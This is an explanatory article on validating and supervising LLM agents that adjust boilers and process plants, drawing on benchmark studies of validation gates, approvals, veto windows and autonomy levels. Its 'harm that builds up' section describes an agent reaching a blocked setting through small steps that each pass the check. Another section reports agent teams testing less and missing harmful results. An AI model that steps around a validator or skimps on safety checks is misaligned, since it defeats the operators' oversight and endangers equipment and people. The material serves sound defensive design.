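Suppose the office boiler normally runs at 60 °C and its cut-out acts at 90 °C. The rooms are normally at 20 °C and frost protection starts at 5 °C. On the cold Monday, the coldest room is at 17 °C, which gives a margin of 12/15, or 0.80. The water at 60 °C has a margin of 1, so $M_{\text{nothing}}$ is the smaller margin, 0.80. Raising the water to 68 °C lowers its margin to 22/30, or 0.73, so $M_{\text{plan}}$ is 0.73. The loss is 0.07, so the plan passes.

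An hour later the rooms have reached 19 °C and the agent asks for 75 °C. Doing nothing would keep the smallest margin at 0.73, while the plan would reduce it to 15/30, or 0.50. The loss of 0.23 exceeds the allowed 0.2, so the gate rejects the plan, even though 75 °C is within the agent's permitted range and 15 degrees below the cut-out. Whether this is too cautious depends on the building. An engineer would have to set the allowed loss to suit the equipment, as with the temperature limits.

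### What happened in 500 simulated runs

Vyas and Mercangöz tested the five configurations with four language models on all 20 scenarios, ten with one fault and ten with two or three. They ran GPT-5 nano through the whole set twice, which brought the total to 500 runs. The first time, it could make a new decision every five minutes while the fault lasted. The second time, like the other three models, it made one decision when a fault appeared and another only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure.

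Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios and lost $399,000 compared with fault-free operation. The prices are illustrative. A fixed charge of $20,000 per stop accounts for $360,000 of the loss, so the savings depend mostly on the number of stops. Each cell below gives the number of plant stops, the saving in thousands of dollars compared with having no agent, and the mean seconds per decision.

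| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 9 / 179 / 21 | 7 / 233 / 8 | 7 / 235 / 66 | 7 / 235 / 76 | 13 / 109 / 138 |
| Second model | 11 / 135 / 29 | 6 / 245 / 20 | 7 / 235 / 96 | 7 / 235 / 66 | 15 / 70 / 164 |
| Digital twin | 5 / 260 / 167 | 7 / 232 / 118 | 7 / 234 / 336 | 7 / 234 / 405 | 12 / 131 / 109 |
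| Gates T0–T3 | 5 / 259 / 42 | 5 / 265 / 28 | 8 / 209 / 219 | 7 / 235 / 196 | 7 / 235 / 90 |
| Gates T0–T4 | 6 / 237 / 143 | 7 / 237 / 99 | 7 / 238 / 398 | 7 / 238 / 361 | 9 / 197 / 191 |

Most of the improvement came from using an agent rather than from validating its actions. With only the check of form, three of the models cut the stops from 18 to 7 when they made decisions sparingly, and no further check changed that number by more than two. Validation mattered more when GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes, and when the agent used Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the three local models.

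The second model's review increased stops in those two situations, from 9 to 11 with repeated decisions and from 13 to 15 with Llama. In the repeated-decision runs, the second model approved some plans that preceded a stop and rejected others that might have helped. Its review reduced stops from 7 to 6 in one column and did not change the number in the other two. These results are weak support for review by a second model, a check that many designers would try first.

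No validator had the fewest stops in every column. Gates T0–T3 had the fewest, or tied for the fewest, in four columns but the most in the fifth. Adding the T4 prediction to these gates increased stops in three columns and reduced them in one. A stricter validator can block helpful actions as well as harmful ones, so the number of rejected plans is a poor measure of safety. In four scenarios, all involving lost condenser cooling, none of the single actions tested would have kept the plant within its limits.

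Gates T0–T3 also produced a large improvement with Llama. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, the agent did nothing when it had only the check of form, but with the gates it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. There were no bad plans to block, so the gates must have helped in another way. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that filling in the record and receiving specific feedback may have guided the small model towards a usable command.

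All these differences are tentative. Each combination of model, validator and scenario ran only once, so a gap of one or two stops could be luck. The configurations also differed in their feedback, in what happened after a rejection and possibly in how they planned. The digital twin copied the simulated plant exactly and had perfect knowledge of its state, whereas a real twin would be less accurate. The plant's clock also stopped during each decision, but a real plant would keep running during a 405-second decision. The models were small, and a stronger one might need less help or make different mistakes.

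### Trying again, and when to stop

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) handles rejected plans with a retry loop like the one in *From Detection to Action*, but adds an agent that turns the reasons for each rejection into a new prompt. After a set number of failures, control passes to a human operator or to a conservative *fallback*, the predetermined behaviour the plant returns to.

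One of their tests used random maps of 4 to 25 operating states. The model had to find a permitted route from a faulty state to normal operation and had up to five retries. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini always found one. Llama 3.2 3B found one on only 25% of the largest maps at the first attempt and 30% after the retries. Although the instructions were to avoid routes that had already failed, most retries repeated one.

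The handover to an operator or a fallback was not tested. When the retries ran out, the program kept the last route in the map test and applied the best available action in a second test with two small heaters. A designer copying this loop should check that a rejected action cannot reach the equipment after the last retry.

Retrying also takes time, and the plant changes in the meantime. On the real heaters, a decision took 34 seconds on average, compared with 12 in simulation. Vyas and Mercangöz attribute the difference largely to the heaters staying on during the retries, which left the model with readings that no longer matched the expected state.

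Better feedback reduces the number of attempts. Vyas and colleagues recommend telling the model which limit the plan broke, by how much and on which piece of equipment. They also suggest counting repeated failures of the same kind as well as the total. In the office, the gateway might return "75 °C leaves too little margin below the boiler cut-out; the highest value that passes is 74 °C". If the agent then proposes 75 °C again, the gateway should stop the exchange, leave the boiler at its last accepted setting and record the failure for the engineer.

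OperAItor allows four proposals per decision. If the judge and the gates reject all four, the system sends no new command and the regulatory loops keep running. This is a reasonable default when the current settings are safe, but it helps little with a leaking drum, where doing nothing also leads to a shutdown.

### Harm that builds up over several actions

All the checks so far assess one plan at a time, so an agent can reach a blocked setting in smaller steps. The office agent in the earlier example could not raise the boiler water from 68 °C to 75 °C. It could request 72 °C instead, which lowers the margin from 0.73 to 0.60 and passes. In a later cycle it could request 75 °C, which lowers the margin from 0.60 to 0.50 and also passes. The gate compares each plan with doing nothing from the present state, so each accepted step lowers the starting margin for the next one.

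Something similar happened in OperAItor when a hydrogen vent lost most of its capacity. In one run, the agent's actions were checked only for form, and in another, a second model also reviewed them. In both runs, the agent repeatedly cut the plant's feed and changed its pressure target. The fault ended, but these changes had upset the balance between the reactor and the column. The drum ran low and the plant stopped, at about minute 237 in one run and minute 246 in the other. A plan selected with the digital twin kept the plant running. A twin's simulation starts from the state that earlier actions have produced, so it includes their accumulated effects. However, it covers only the next 30 minutes, and a slow drain can take longer.

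*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that many violations result from a sequence of actions, none of which is a violation by itself. Its examples come from office software. Reading a confidential database and sending an email may each be harmless, but sending the email after reading the database may leak the data. An ordinary permission system allows both because it doesn't consider earlier actions.

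They propose a rule that takes four inputs: the agent's identity, its past actions, the action it proposes next, and shared facts about what other agents have done. The rule returns a number between 0 and 1 for the probability of a violation. If several rules apply, the combined probability that at least one is broken is

$$v = 1 - (1-\pi_1)(1-\pi_2)\cdots(1-\pi_n),$$

where each $\pi$ is the result of one rule. Five rules that each return 0.1 give a combined value of 0.41, which could block an action that no single rule would. The formula treats the rules as independent, and two rules about the same boiler probably aren't.

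The validator rarely has to reread the whole history, because it can keep a short running record and update it after each action. For the office, this record might hold the number of rooms lowered since midnight, the total change in boiler temperature since a person last approved it, and the time since the last change. The authority table already requires a person's approval to lower more than ten rooms within an hour, but a running total for the night would also catch an agent that lowered ten rooms every hour from midnight to three.

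Kaptein and colleagues offer a framework but no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing software of this kind. The group acknowledges that the probabilities have not yet been calibrated against real violations. But simple counters don't need calibrated probabilities, and there is a working example on real equipment.

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let agents change setpoints on an air-handling plant of the kind used for industrial dry rooms. Every command passes through the same code, which checks that the setpoint is on the list for that run, that the value is in range and that no person has written to the plant recently. It then checks the size of the step, the total change within the hour, the cumulative change and the time since the last change. If the command passes, the code writes the value and reads it back. The agents brought the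 controlled reading into its target band in 12 of 14 live runs. This was a small trial on one plant, but it shows that an agent can still do its job when the code limits its sequence of changes.

Other rules concern order and timing. For example, the office agent should not change the boiler again until the water has responded to the previous change. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most research expresses such rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what must happen before, after or until something else. One version works with continuous readings such as temperature and measures both whether a rule holds and by how much. A validator could then distinguish a boiler that stayed 15 degrees below its limit from one that stayed half a degree below.

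Agents have difficulty following timing rules by themselves. In *SafeMind* (2025), which tests agents that plan physical tasks, constraints on time were the hardest kind for every agent, partly because language models miscount steps. One agent satisfied them only 20.4% of the time, while an agent with a monitor that checked each action just before execution reached 84.0%. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies the rules while the model is generating its action, which gave full compliance on its benchmarks. Software still can't enforce a rule about order until someone has written it, and nobody would have written one for the hydrogen vent unless they had foreseen how the reactor and the drum affect each other.

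### Agents in teams check less

Several designs divide the work among a monitoring agent, a planning agent and a validating agent, much as a well-run control room separates duties. However, each agent may do only its own part and rely on the others to check the whole.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No solution could meet both goals, so the agents had to trade one off against the other.

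When Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, worked in teams, the share of cases it caught was 59 percentage points lower than when it worked alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and about 1 and 5 for two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others lost between 12 and 17. A good result from a single agent therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team of the same model will behave.

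In the transcripts, agents in teams tested the finished software less often, noticed harmful results less often and were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. These behaviours may explain the difference between teams and single agents. Together they statistically accounted for 84% of it in the sepsis task, but much less in the recommender task, and the researchers observed the behaviours without controlling them, so the causal link is uncertain.

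Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager first write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished system, with permission to change any part of it.

The study covered only Claude models doing software and consulting work, so its numbers do not apply to boilers or distillation columns, but the division of labour is similar enough to be a warning. If an office used three agents, one should be explicitly assigned to check the complete action against the building's readings. It should not be given the study's permission to change anything. It should be able to reject a plan or call the engineer, but its own commands should pass through the same gateway as everyone else's.

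### What a human reviewer knows that the checks don't

An engineer who approves "raise boiler water to 68 °C" is judging several things at once, and code can check many of them. It can confirm that the value is in range, that the cited readings exist, that nobody has recently changed the setting by hand and that the night's total is within its limit. It runs these checks the same way at any hour and after any number of requests. A simulation can also replace part of the engineer's judgement by predicting the action's effects, provided it resembles the building.

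That condition is harder to meet in a real building than in a benchmark, because filters clog, people leave windows open and old valves no longer close fully. A twin that lacks these details will simulate a slightly different building, and its forecast will give no sign of the mismatch.

The gates have a similar weakness. Every verdict depends on a description of the plant written by people, and Misra and colleagues warn that incomplete procedures or wrong limits will produce misleading verdicts. T1 can confirm that the log contains a reading of 17 °C, but it can't detect that somebody has put a fan heater under the thermometer unless another sensor gives a conflicting reading. The framework also captures little of the operators' unwritten local knowledge.

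Suppose the engineer knows that contractors will have the north-side ducts open from seven o'clock. The engineer would postpone the change even though the proposed 68 °C is within range, the evidence is sound and the simulation predicts comfortable rooms. An entry in the control system could hold the setting until the work ends, but somebody has to think of making it. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* recommends letting agents take over more verification only where evidence shows they do at least as well as the checks they replace, but that comparison is impossible for a fact that nobody recorded.

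When requesting approval, it would be more useful to ask the engineer something the gateway has not checked, such as whether anyone is working on the north-side ducts this morning. Asking the engineer to confirm that 68 is less than 75 wastes their attention, because the gateway has already checked that.

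## Choosing where a person stands and how long an action can wait

The engineer's knowledge of the open ducts is useful only if the request arrives while there is still time to refuse it. The *time budget* is the time between the start of a fault and the harm it causes. Detecting the fault, choosing and checking a response, notifying somebody and moving the equipment each take some of it, and the person gets the rest:

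$$t_{\text{person}} = t_{\text{harm}} - t_{\text{detection}} - t_{\text{model}} - t_{\text{validator}} - t_{\text{notification}} - t_{\text{equipment}}$$

If the time left for a person to approve an action is shorter than the time they need to respond at that hour, the design can't depend on their approval, however good their judgement is.

### A cold room and a failed pump

Suppose a mistaken timetable entry switches the office boiler off at eleven on a Friday night. The agent has no authority to switch it back on, so the engineer has to decide. It is 18 °C inside and −10 °C outside.

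An unheated room loses heat in proportion to the difference between inside and outside, so it cools quickly at first and then more slowly. Its *time constant* is the time this difference takes to shrink to about 37% of its starting value. With a time constant of 20 hours, the temperature after $t$ hours is

$$T(t) = -10 + 28\,e^{-t/20},$$

and the room reaches 2 °C after $20 \ln(28/12)$, or about 17 hours. By then the pipes in the outside walls are at risk. Frost protection should have started the heating earlier, but a cautious budget leaves it out.

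Of those 17 hours, the agent needs perhaps 20 minutes to confirm that the rooms are cooling, and two more minutes to run the model and the validator and send the message. Warming the building again might take two hours. That leaves the engineer about 14.5 hours to decide. An engineer who sleeps until seven still has until almost two in the afternoon, so the agent can easily wait for approval.

How long an action can wait depends on which harm the designer wants to prevent. The same room falls to 16 °C in about an hour and a half, so on a weekday morning an engineer who takes two hours to answer is too late to keep the office staff from getting cold.

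Process plants can leave much less time to act. In one OperAItor scenario, the pump that returns reflux to the distillation column fails 10 minutes into the simulation. The column's lowest tray runs short of liquid, and the protective system stops the plant at minute 16.9, 6.9 minutes after the failure. In another scenario, the same pump fails at minute 15 and the plant stops at minute 21.9. The interval is the same, which confirms that the benchmark's times count from the start of the simulation.

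| | GPT-5 nano, gates T0–T3 | Qwen3 8B, gates T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pump failure to plant stop | 414 s | 414 s |
| Detection | 120 s | 120 s |
| Model and validator | 28 s | 398 s |
| Left for the message, the person and the pump | 266 s, or 4.4 minutes | None: 104 s too late |

Vyas and Mercangöz report these figures separately and do not do the subtraction themselves, so the result is a rough estimate. The detection time comes from a separate test of the same fault, and the decision times are averages over all 20 scenarios. Even so, the fast configuration leaves enough time for an operator in the control room, but probably not for one at home.

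The benchmark stopped the plant's clock during each decision, so the agents' thinking time did not count. Four of the 25 combinations of model and validator took longer to decide, on average, than the 294 seconds that remain after detection, yet they could still receive credit for saving the plant. Llama 3.2 3B started standby pumps within two and a half minutes of a failure, but that figure also leaves out decision time. Adding that configuration's average of 90 seconds per decision brings it to within four minutes, which is still in time for the reflux pump.

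The budget varies widely within this one plant. The next table covers the eight single faults that stop it when nobody intervenes.

| Fault | Minutes from fault to plant stop |
|---|---|
| Reflux pump fails | 6.9 |
| Product pump at the top of the column fails | 12.4 |
| Condenser loses most of its cooling | 13.2 |
| Reflux drum leaks | 36.2 |
| Pump at the bottom of the column fails | 38.7 |
| Feed pump fails | 71.1 |
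| Hydrogen vent loses capacity | 167.8 |
| Reactor pressure sensor reads low | 187.5 |

After a vent fault, an operator could reasonably approve each action, even though the monitoring software took 8.5 minutes to confirm the fault in a test. After a reflux-pump failure, waiting for approval would often take too long to save the plant. A bad action can also reduce the time available to respond. When GPT-5 nano lowered the target level of the leaking drum, that time fell from 36 minutes to about 13.

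All these stops are protective. They interrupt production and require a restart, but nobody in the simulation gets hurt. If there is no time for a person to intervene and nobody trusts the agent to act alone, letting the protective system stop the plant is a legitimate choice.

### What a stopped clock hides

*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) measured how much slowing or pausing the environment can raise an agent's score. It used 100 small computer games, run at normal speed, in slow motion and paused while the model was thinking. GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 57% when they ran 64 times slower and 75% when they paused. More reasoning effort raised the normal-speed score only from 8% to 9%, but raised the score from 58% to 66% on versions of the same games that did not require quick reactions.

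These games involve tasks like clicking on moving keys, so the percentages don't apply to a distillation column, though the error would probably be in the same direction. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) warns that scores from paused games may not predict performance in running ones, and *Realtime-Bench* (2026) notes that deliberating longer can improve a decision but leave too little time to carry it out.

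Aggarwal and Welleck also let Astra write code. Its scripts monitored the screen and clicked between the model's replies, and its live pass rate rose to 31%. A plant designer can build in something similar by having ordinary code start the standby pump as soon as the first one stops, which gives the agent and the operator time to find out why it stopped.

### Deciding beforehand

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. The developers set limits before the work began, planned it with the agent, watched it in progress and reviewed it afterwards. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. The interviews describe what the developers do but don't measure how well it works. A person overseeing equipment can take at least three more positions: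 approving each action, having a fixed time to object, or being called only for exceptions. One building can use all seven for different actions.

*Setting goals and limits in advance* is the position used in the office's authority table. The engineer sets the ranges and the gateway enforces them day and night, so the agent can act without delay. Setting the ranges takes perhaps a few days of work at the start, and more work whenever the building changes.

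This position catches foreseen errors at any hour. It misses a harmful action that stays within the limits, such as heating rooms whose ducts are open. It suits small, frequent changes and fast faults for which the right response is known. For the reflux pump, the operators could give the agent standing permission to start the standby pump if the reflux pump has stopped and the flow reads zero.

Such permissions should expire. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents that act outside a chat window, recommends that each permission specify the resource, the operation, the bounds on its values, an expiry date and any approval it requires. The office's winter permissions could expire in April, so someone would have to review them before the next winter.

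*Approving a plan* suits a series of actions that belong together. Before a long weekend, the office agent might propose lowering all 40 rooms from 20 to 16 °C on Friday evening and warming them again early on Tuesday. The gateway limits each room to 1 °C per half-hour, so the plan requires 320 commands. The engineer can approve them all at once on Friday afternoon without delaying any of them.

People can have different degrees of control over the agent's plan. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), a user acting as a "collaborator" edits the plan directly, a "consultant" asks for changes, which the agent makes, and an "approver" can only see the plan. For a weekend shutdown, the engineer should be able to edit the plan, because changing the start time from six to four is quicker than explaining the change to the agent.

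An engineer reviewing a plan can spot wrong aims, missing steps and bad timing, for example because they know a team is coming in on Sunday. But the plan doesn't show mistakes in the commands that follow. If the engineer approves a plan to warm the building on Tuesday and the command is dated Wednesday, staff will be cold on Tuesday. Code should therefore compare every command with the approved plan.

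### Approving each action

In the strict form of keeping a person in the loop, the agent proposes one action, stops, and waits. The simplest screen offers two buttons, allow and deny. Some products also let the person edit the proposal, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Editing is useful, but the validator has to check the edited value too, because a tired engineer can type 86 instead of 68.

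A reviewer who reads the request can catch a wrong value, a wrong device and, most usefully, a conflict with something that no sensor records. But every action has to wait for the reviewer to respond, and reviewing adds to their work. If the office agent proposed a change in every third cycle, it would send 48 requests a day, 16 of them between ten at night and six in the morning. At two minutes each, they would take more than an hour and a half of the engineer's day. People who get many such requests also tend to start approving them without scrutiny. Anthropic and Perplexity have both reported this problem, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

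Grouping related requests reduces the number of interruptions. Another approach, described in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), is to suspend only the action awaiting approval and let the agent do other work until the answer arrives. In a building, that work may affect the same equipment. An agent waiting for permission to raise the boiler temperature could meanwhile turn up 40 thermostats, and the engineer would then be judging the request on outdated conditions. The gateway should lock related settings until the engineer answers.

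Approval of single actions is best kept for those that are rare, hard to undo and able to wait. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that agents operating a computer get confirmation before actions that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope, while logging and a later check may be enough for low-risk steps. In the office, setting a room to 26 °C for a visitor with a medical condition is a reasonable case for approval, because the value is outside the agent's range, the need is real, and waiting an hour does little harm.

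### A window for objections

A *veto window* is a fixed delay during which a person can cancel an announced action that otherwise goes ahead. For example, the office agent might send the engineer this message on a Friday afternoon: "Few people are in the building. Fresh air supply will drop to the minimum at 14:15 unless you cancel." If the engineer knows that 80 guests are arriving at 15:00, they can cancel the change with one tap. Otherwise they can ignore the message.

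A veto window differs from approval mainly in that it treats silence as consent. *Right to History* (2026), a design for recording and controlling agents' actions, treats an approval request that times out as rejected. The designer has to decide which default does less harm for the particular action. Fresh air at the design minimum is acceptable by definition, so an unread message does little harm. The same window on a door lock would let the agent unlock the building for anyone whenever the engineer was in a meeting.

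The window must be longer than the person usually takes to respond and shorter than what remains of the time budget. For the reflux pump, a two-minute window would leave about 2.4 minutes to deliver the message and start the pump, which might work in a staffed control room. An engineer asleep at home would not respond within any window short enough to save the plant, so the window would only delay the agent before it acted alone.

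The engineer's time to respond should start when the phone confirms delivery. If the agent starts counting when it sends the message, the time can run out while the engineer is in a lift without signal. At night, when nobody reads such messages, the office should use another arrangement, which for ventilation can be the timetable.

Veto windows take a person only a few seconds per announcement, and they catch mistakes that are obvious to somebody with local knowledge. They are poor at catching errors that take study to find. They also leave poor records, because a month without a veto may mean either that every action was sensible or that nobody opened the messages, so it's worth asking for an occasional acknowledgement.

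### Watching with a stop control

A person who watches the agent work can see how the plant actually responds, which a proposal doesn't show. The engineer might see that the water has reached 68 °C while the north side stays cold, and stop the agent before it raises the temperature again. Watching doesn't slow the agent down, because it doesn't have to wait for anyone.

Having a person watch and intervene works only if they can react before the action has much effect. The office boiler's temperature can change by at most 10 °C an hour, so if an engineer takes five minutes to react, it changes by less than 1 °C. A door unlocks in under a second, so someone could enter before a person watching on a screen can lock it again.

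Having a person watch continuously is also the most expensive option. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs, and few offices will pay for that. A chemical plant already has people in its control room, but they have other things to monitor. Continuous watching suits short periods of higher risk, such as the first warm-up after the Christmas closure, with the engineer on site for the morning.

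The stop control needs as much thought as the display. At the highest level of autonomy in the scheme by Feng and colleagues, the user can read the activity logs, but the only control is an emergency switch that shuts off everything the agent does. They leave open how to design this switch. A single switch is probably too blunt for a building, because an engineer who distrusts the boiler changes would also have to give up sensible thermostat changes, and may hesitate to use it. Separate stops for heating and ventilation would make the decision easier. Each should also cancel any queued commands, or the boiler may get another instruction a minute after the engineer has stopped the agent.

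### Reviewing afterwards

Reviewing actions afterward adds no delay, and one person can look through a week of them in half an hour. The review can reveal patterns that don't show in a single request, such as an agent that overheats the north side of a building every Monday. Because some harm has already happened by the time the reviewer sees the pattern, this position suits actions that are low-stakes, frequent and easy to reverse.

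Two papers on software agents suggest that reviewers also miss defects and errors there. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the steps of a computer-using agent. Participants missed small errors with large effects. A new display that spelled out the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

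Some defects in the office also don't appear in the agent's log. If the thermometer in one room reads 2 °C too high, the log can show a steady 20 °C and every command can pass the gates while the room is at 18 °C. The engineer wouldn't find the error by reading the log, but a check with a hand-held thermometer would quickly reveal it. A useful review therefore starts from evidence that the agent didn't supply, such as gas meter readings, complaints and spot checks in two or three rooms.

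### Calling a person only for exceptions

In the last arrangement, the agent works alone until a set condition occurs, then calls a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of three common patterns for human control, along with approval before an action and review after it. Typical triggers are sensitive data, an irreversible operation, or low confidence. The pattern can differ by task and tool, so the office agent could work alone on thermostats and call about everything else.

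The person answers few requests and has some reason to take each one seriously. But they never see an error that doesn't set off a trigger, so the choice of triggers is the critical part of the design.

An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much labour this saves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. The second system may have given much better warning of its errors. A buyer should ask for the review rate as well as the accuracy.

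Calling a person only for exceptions suits actions that are usually routine but occasionally need judgement, provided the person can respond in the time available. The engineer has hours to respond to the boiler that went off on a Friday night. For the reflux pump, the call should go out at the same time as the command to start the standby.

### Approvals that go stale

The plant keeps changing while an action waits for a person. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives an example from insurance. An agent may approve claims below $5,000 without a senior colleague, and it approves one at $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, so the approval is no longer valid.

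Suppose the office agent needs approval for boiler changes. At 6:40 it asks to raise the water to 68 °C because the north side is at 17 °C. The engineer sees the message at 8:30 and taps "allow". By then a plumber has closed the valve to the north-side radiators, so the hotter water can't reach the cold rooms and overheats the others. The agent, the engineer and the plumber all acted reasonably on the information they had.

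In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured how often approvals expire in this way in five simulated computer systems, including a wireless sensor network and a job scheduler. Whenever a rule-based checker approved an action, they tested the same action against the system's readings eight simulator steps later. Depending on the system, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals were no longer valid.

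Their remedy gives each approval a lifetime. It divides the distance to the limit by the recent speed of change:

$$\text{lifetime} = \frac{\text{distance to the limit}}{\text{average recent change per step}}$$

An upper cap also applies. In the office, suppose the approval for hotter water makes sense while the north side is below 19 °C. At 17 °C, the north side is 2 °C below that threshold. If the temperature has been changing by 0.1 °C per ten-minute cycle, the approval lasts 20 cycles, or 200 minutes. At 0.5 °C per cycle, it lasts 40 minutes.

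With this rule, the share of expired approvals fell to between 0% and 1.8%. Part of that drop could have come from refusing more actions, so Shraga and colleagues also compared performance in the sensor network. The average score was −960 both with the rule and with no expiry, but fell to −1,200 when every approval had a fixed deadline. They made this comparison in only one simulator.

The rule reacts slowly to sudden changes because each new change counts for only a tenth of the average. If the sun comes out and the north side jumps from 17 to 17.5 °C in one cycle, the average rises only from 0.1 to 0.14. The formula then allows an approval based on the new reading to stand for ten more cycles, but at the actual rate of 0.5 °C per cycle it should stand for only three. Shraga and colleagues call the method a heuristic and offer no guarantee of safety.

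An expiry time also wouldn't have revealed the closed valve. At 8:30 the request was 110 minutes old and the rooms might still have been at 17 °C. So the gateway needs to check the building again just before it acts. In *Right to History*, an approved action goes back through the full set of checks, because permissions may have changed while it waited. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties each approval to the current state, the version of the plan and an expiry time, and allows it to be used only once. Single use matters in a building because an agent that could reuse the approval could set the boiler back to 68 °C every morning for the rest of the winter.

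Saving the request exactly as the engineer saw it is necessary but not sufficient. *Agent-First Tool API* resumes from such a snapshot so that the parameters can't drift. A request for 68 °C will therefore still be for 68 °C when it runs, but that temperature may no longer be a good idea.

A literal reading of "any change cancels the approval" would make approvals useless in a building, where some temperature changes every minute. The request has to name the readings that matter. Shraga and colleagues propose a "freshness contract" that records what the reviewer checked, when, how the approval expires and what happens then. For the boiler it might look like this:

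- **Action:** raise the water from 60 to 68 °C, once.
- **Grounds:** north-side rooms at 17 °C, read at 6:40.
- **Valid until:** 9:00, or earlier if the rooms reach 19 °C, a heating valve closes or a person changes the boiler.
- **After that:** leave the boiler as it is and ask again with new readings.

The age counts from the reading at 6:40. Counting from the tap at 8:30 would make the oldest information look fresh.

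### An experiment with three levels of autonomy

Expiry and rechecking guard against late answers but not careless ones. There is some evidence that asking less often does no harm where carelessness is the concern. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, had 450 people in the United States use an agent that wrote their messages in a group chat. The chat was either a work meeting or a discussion to plan a family trip, with computer characters as the colleagues or relatives. Participants had first given real personal information, including facts they did not want the others to know.

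The researchers compared three arrangements. With no autonomy, the participant approved or edited every message. With risk-dependent autonomy, the agent sent messages by itself but asked the participant before sending any that a second model flagged as possibly sensitive. With full autonomy, the participant could only watch. The study also varied how much personal information the agent could read.

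Risk-dependent autonomy lowered privacy concern by 0.79 points and raised trust by 0.49 points on the survey's scales, compared with having participants approve every message. Full autonomy made no significant difference to either. Participants with risk-dependent autonomy also felt more in control than those who approved every message, although they had less control. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests tire people and shift responsibility onto them.

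They also asked whether people noticed when the agent had revealed something private:

| Arrangement | Participants who correctly identified leaks |
|---|---|
| No autonomy: approve every message | 62% |
| Risk-dependent autonomy | 68% |
| Full autonomy | 58% |

With roughly 150 people in each arrangement, a gap of six percentage points could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude only that people who answered fewer requests were no worse at noticing leaks. Even in the best group, about a third of people missed the leaks.

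The experiment concerned chat messages, in which a person can see a leaked secret, whereas an equipment command such as "boiler water to 68 °C" looks the same whether or not the ducts are open. The participants were also awake and looking at the screen. The arrangement depends on its detector, which raised only 3 false alarms in 2,250 messages but missed 61 disclosures, about one in six. If the detector missed a problem in a building, nobody would call the engineer. The result supports asking people about only some plant actions, but their feeling of control is a poor measure of whether the right actions are being selected.

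### Where the engineer stands in the office

The table below applies these positions to the actions in the authority table. The last column matters most because it covers times such as three in the morning, when nobody may be available to respond. The waiting times, like the limits they accompany, are illustrative, and an engineer would need to replace them with measurements from the building.

| Action | Where the person stands | How long it can wait | If nobody responds |
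|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat changes within the range | Sets limits in advance; reviews a sample each week | No wait | The change goes ahead |
| Lowering all 40 rooms for a long weekend | Approves the plan | Until Friday afternoon | The rooms follow the timetable |
| A room temperature outside the range | Approves each action | About an hour | The room stays within the range |
| Boiler water between 55 and 75 °C | Sets limits in advance; answers a call if the water does not follow | No wait | The agent can only advise; the boiler's own controls continue |
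| Boiler water up to 80 °C while two sensors read below 8 °C | Grants permission in advance; gets a call at the same time | No wait | The change goes ahead and ends when the condition does |
| Less fresh air in working hours | Has a 15-minute veto window | 15 minutes | The change goes ahead, but never below the design minimum |
| First warm-up after the Christmas closure | Watches on site with a stop control | Until the engineer arrives | The timetable heats the building without the agent |
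| Switching the boiler back on after a timetable error | Answers a call and decides | About 14 hours at −10 °C, if the harm is frozen pipes | The boiler stays off; frost protection remains |
| Stopping the boiler or air handler; resetting the cut-out | Decides and acts personally | As long as the protective devices work | Nothing changes |
| Door locks and gas valve | Reads the agent's report and acts personally | No reliance on the agent in an emergency | The fire alarm and gas detector act independently |

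## Deciding when the agent must call a person

Several of the office's arrangements rely on the agent calling the engineer at the right moment. Pipes can freeze if it calls too late, and the engineer will mute the phone if it calls about everything. The designer has to decide which situations trigger a call, and which of them ordinary code can recognise without relying on the language model's self-assessment.

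### Six triggers

| Trigger | Example in the office | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The action is outside the agent's authority | Switching the boiler back on | Code compares the action with the authority table |
| Sensor evidence is missing or contradictory | Two thermometers in one room differ by 4 °C | Code checks the age of each reading and compares neighbouring sensors |
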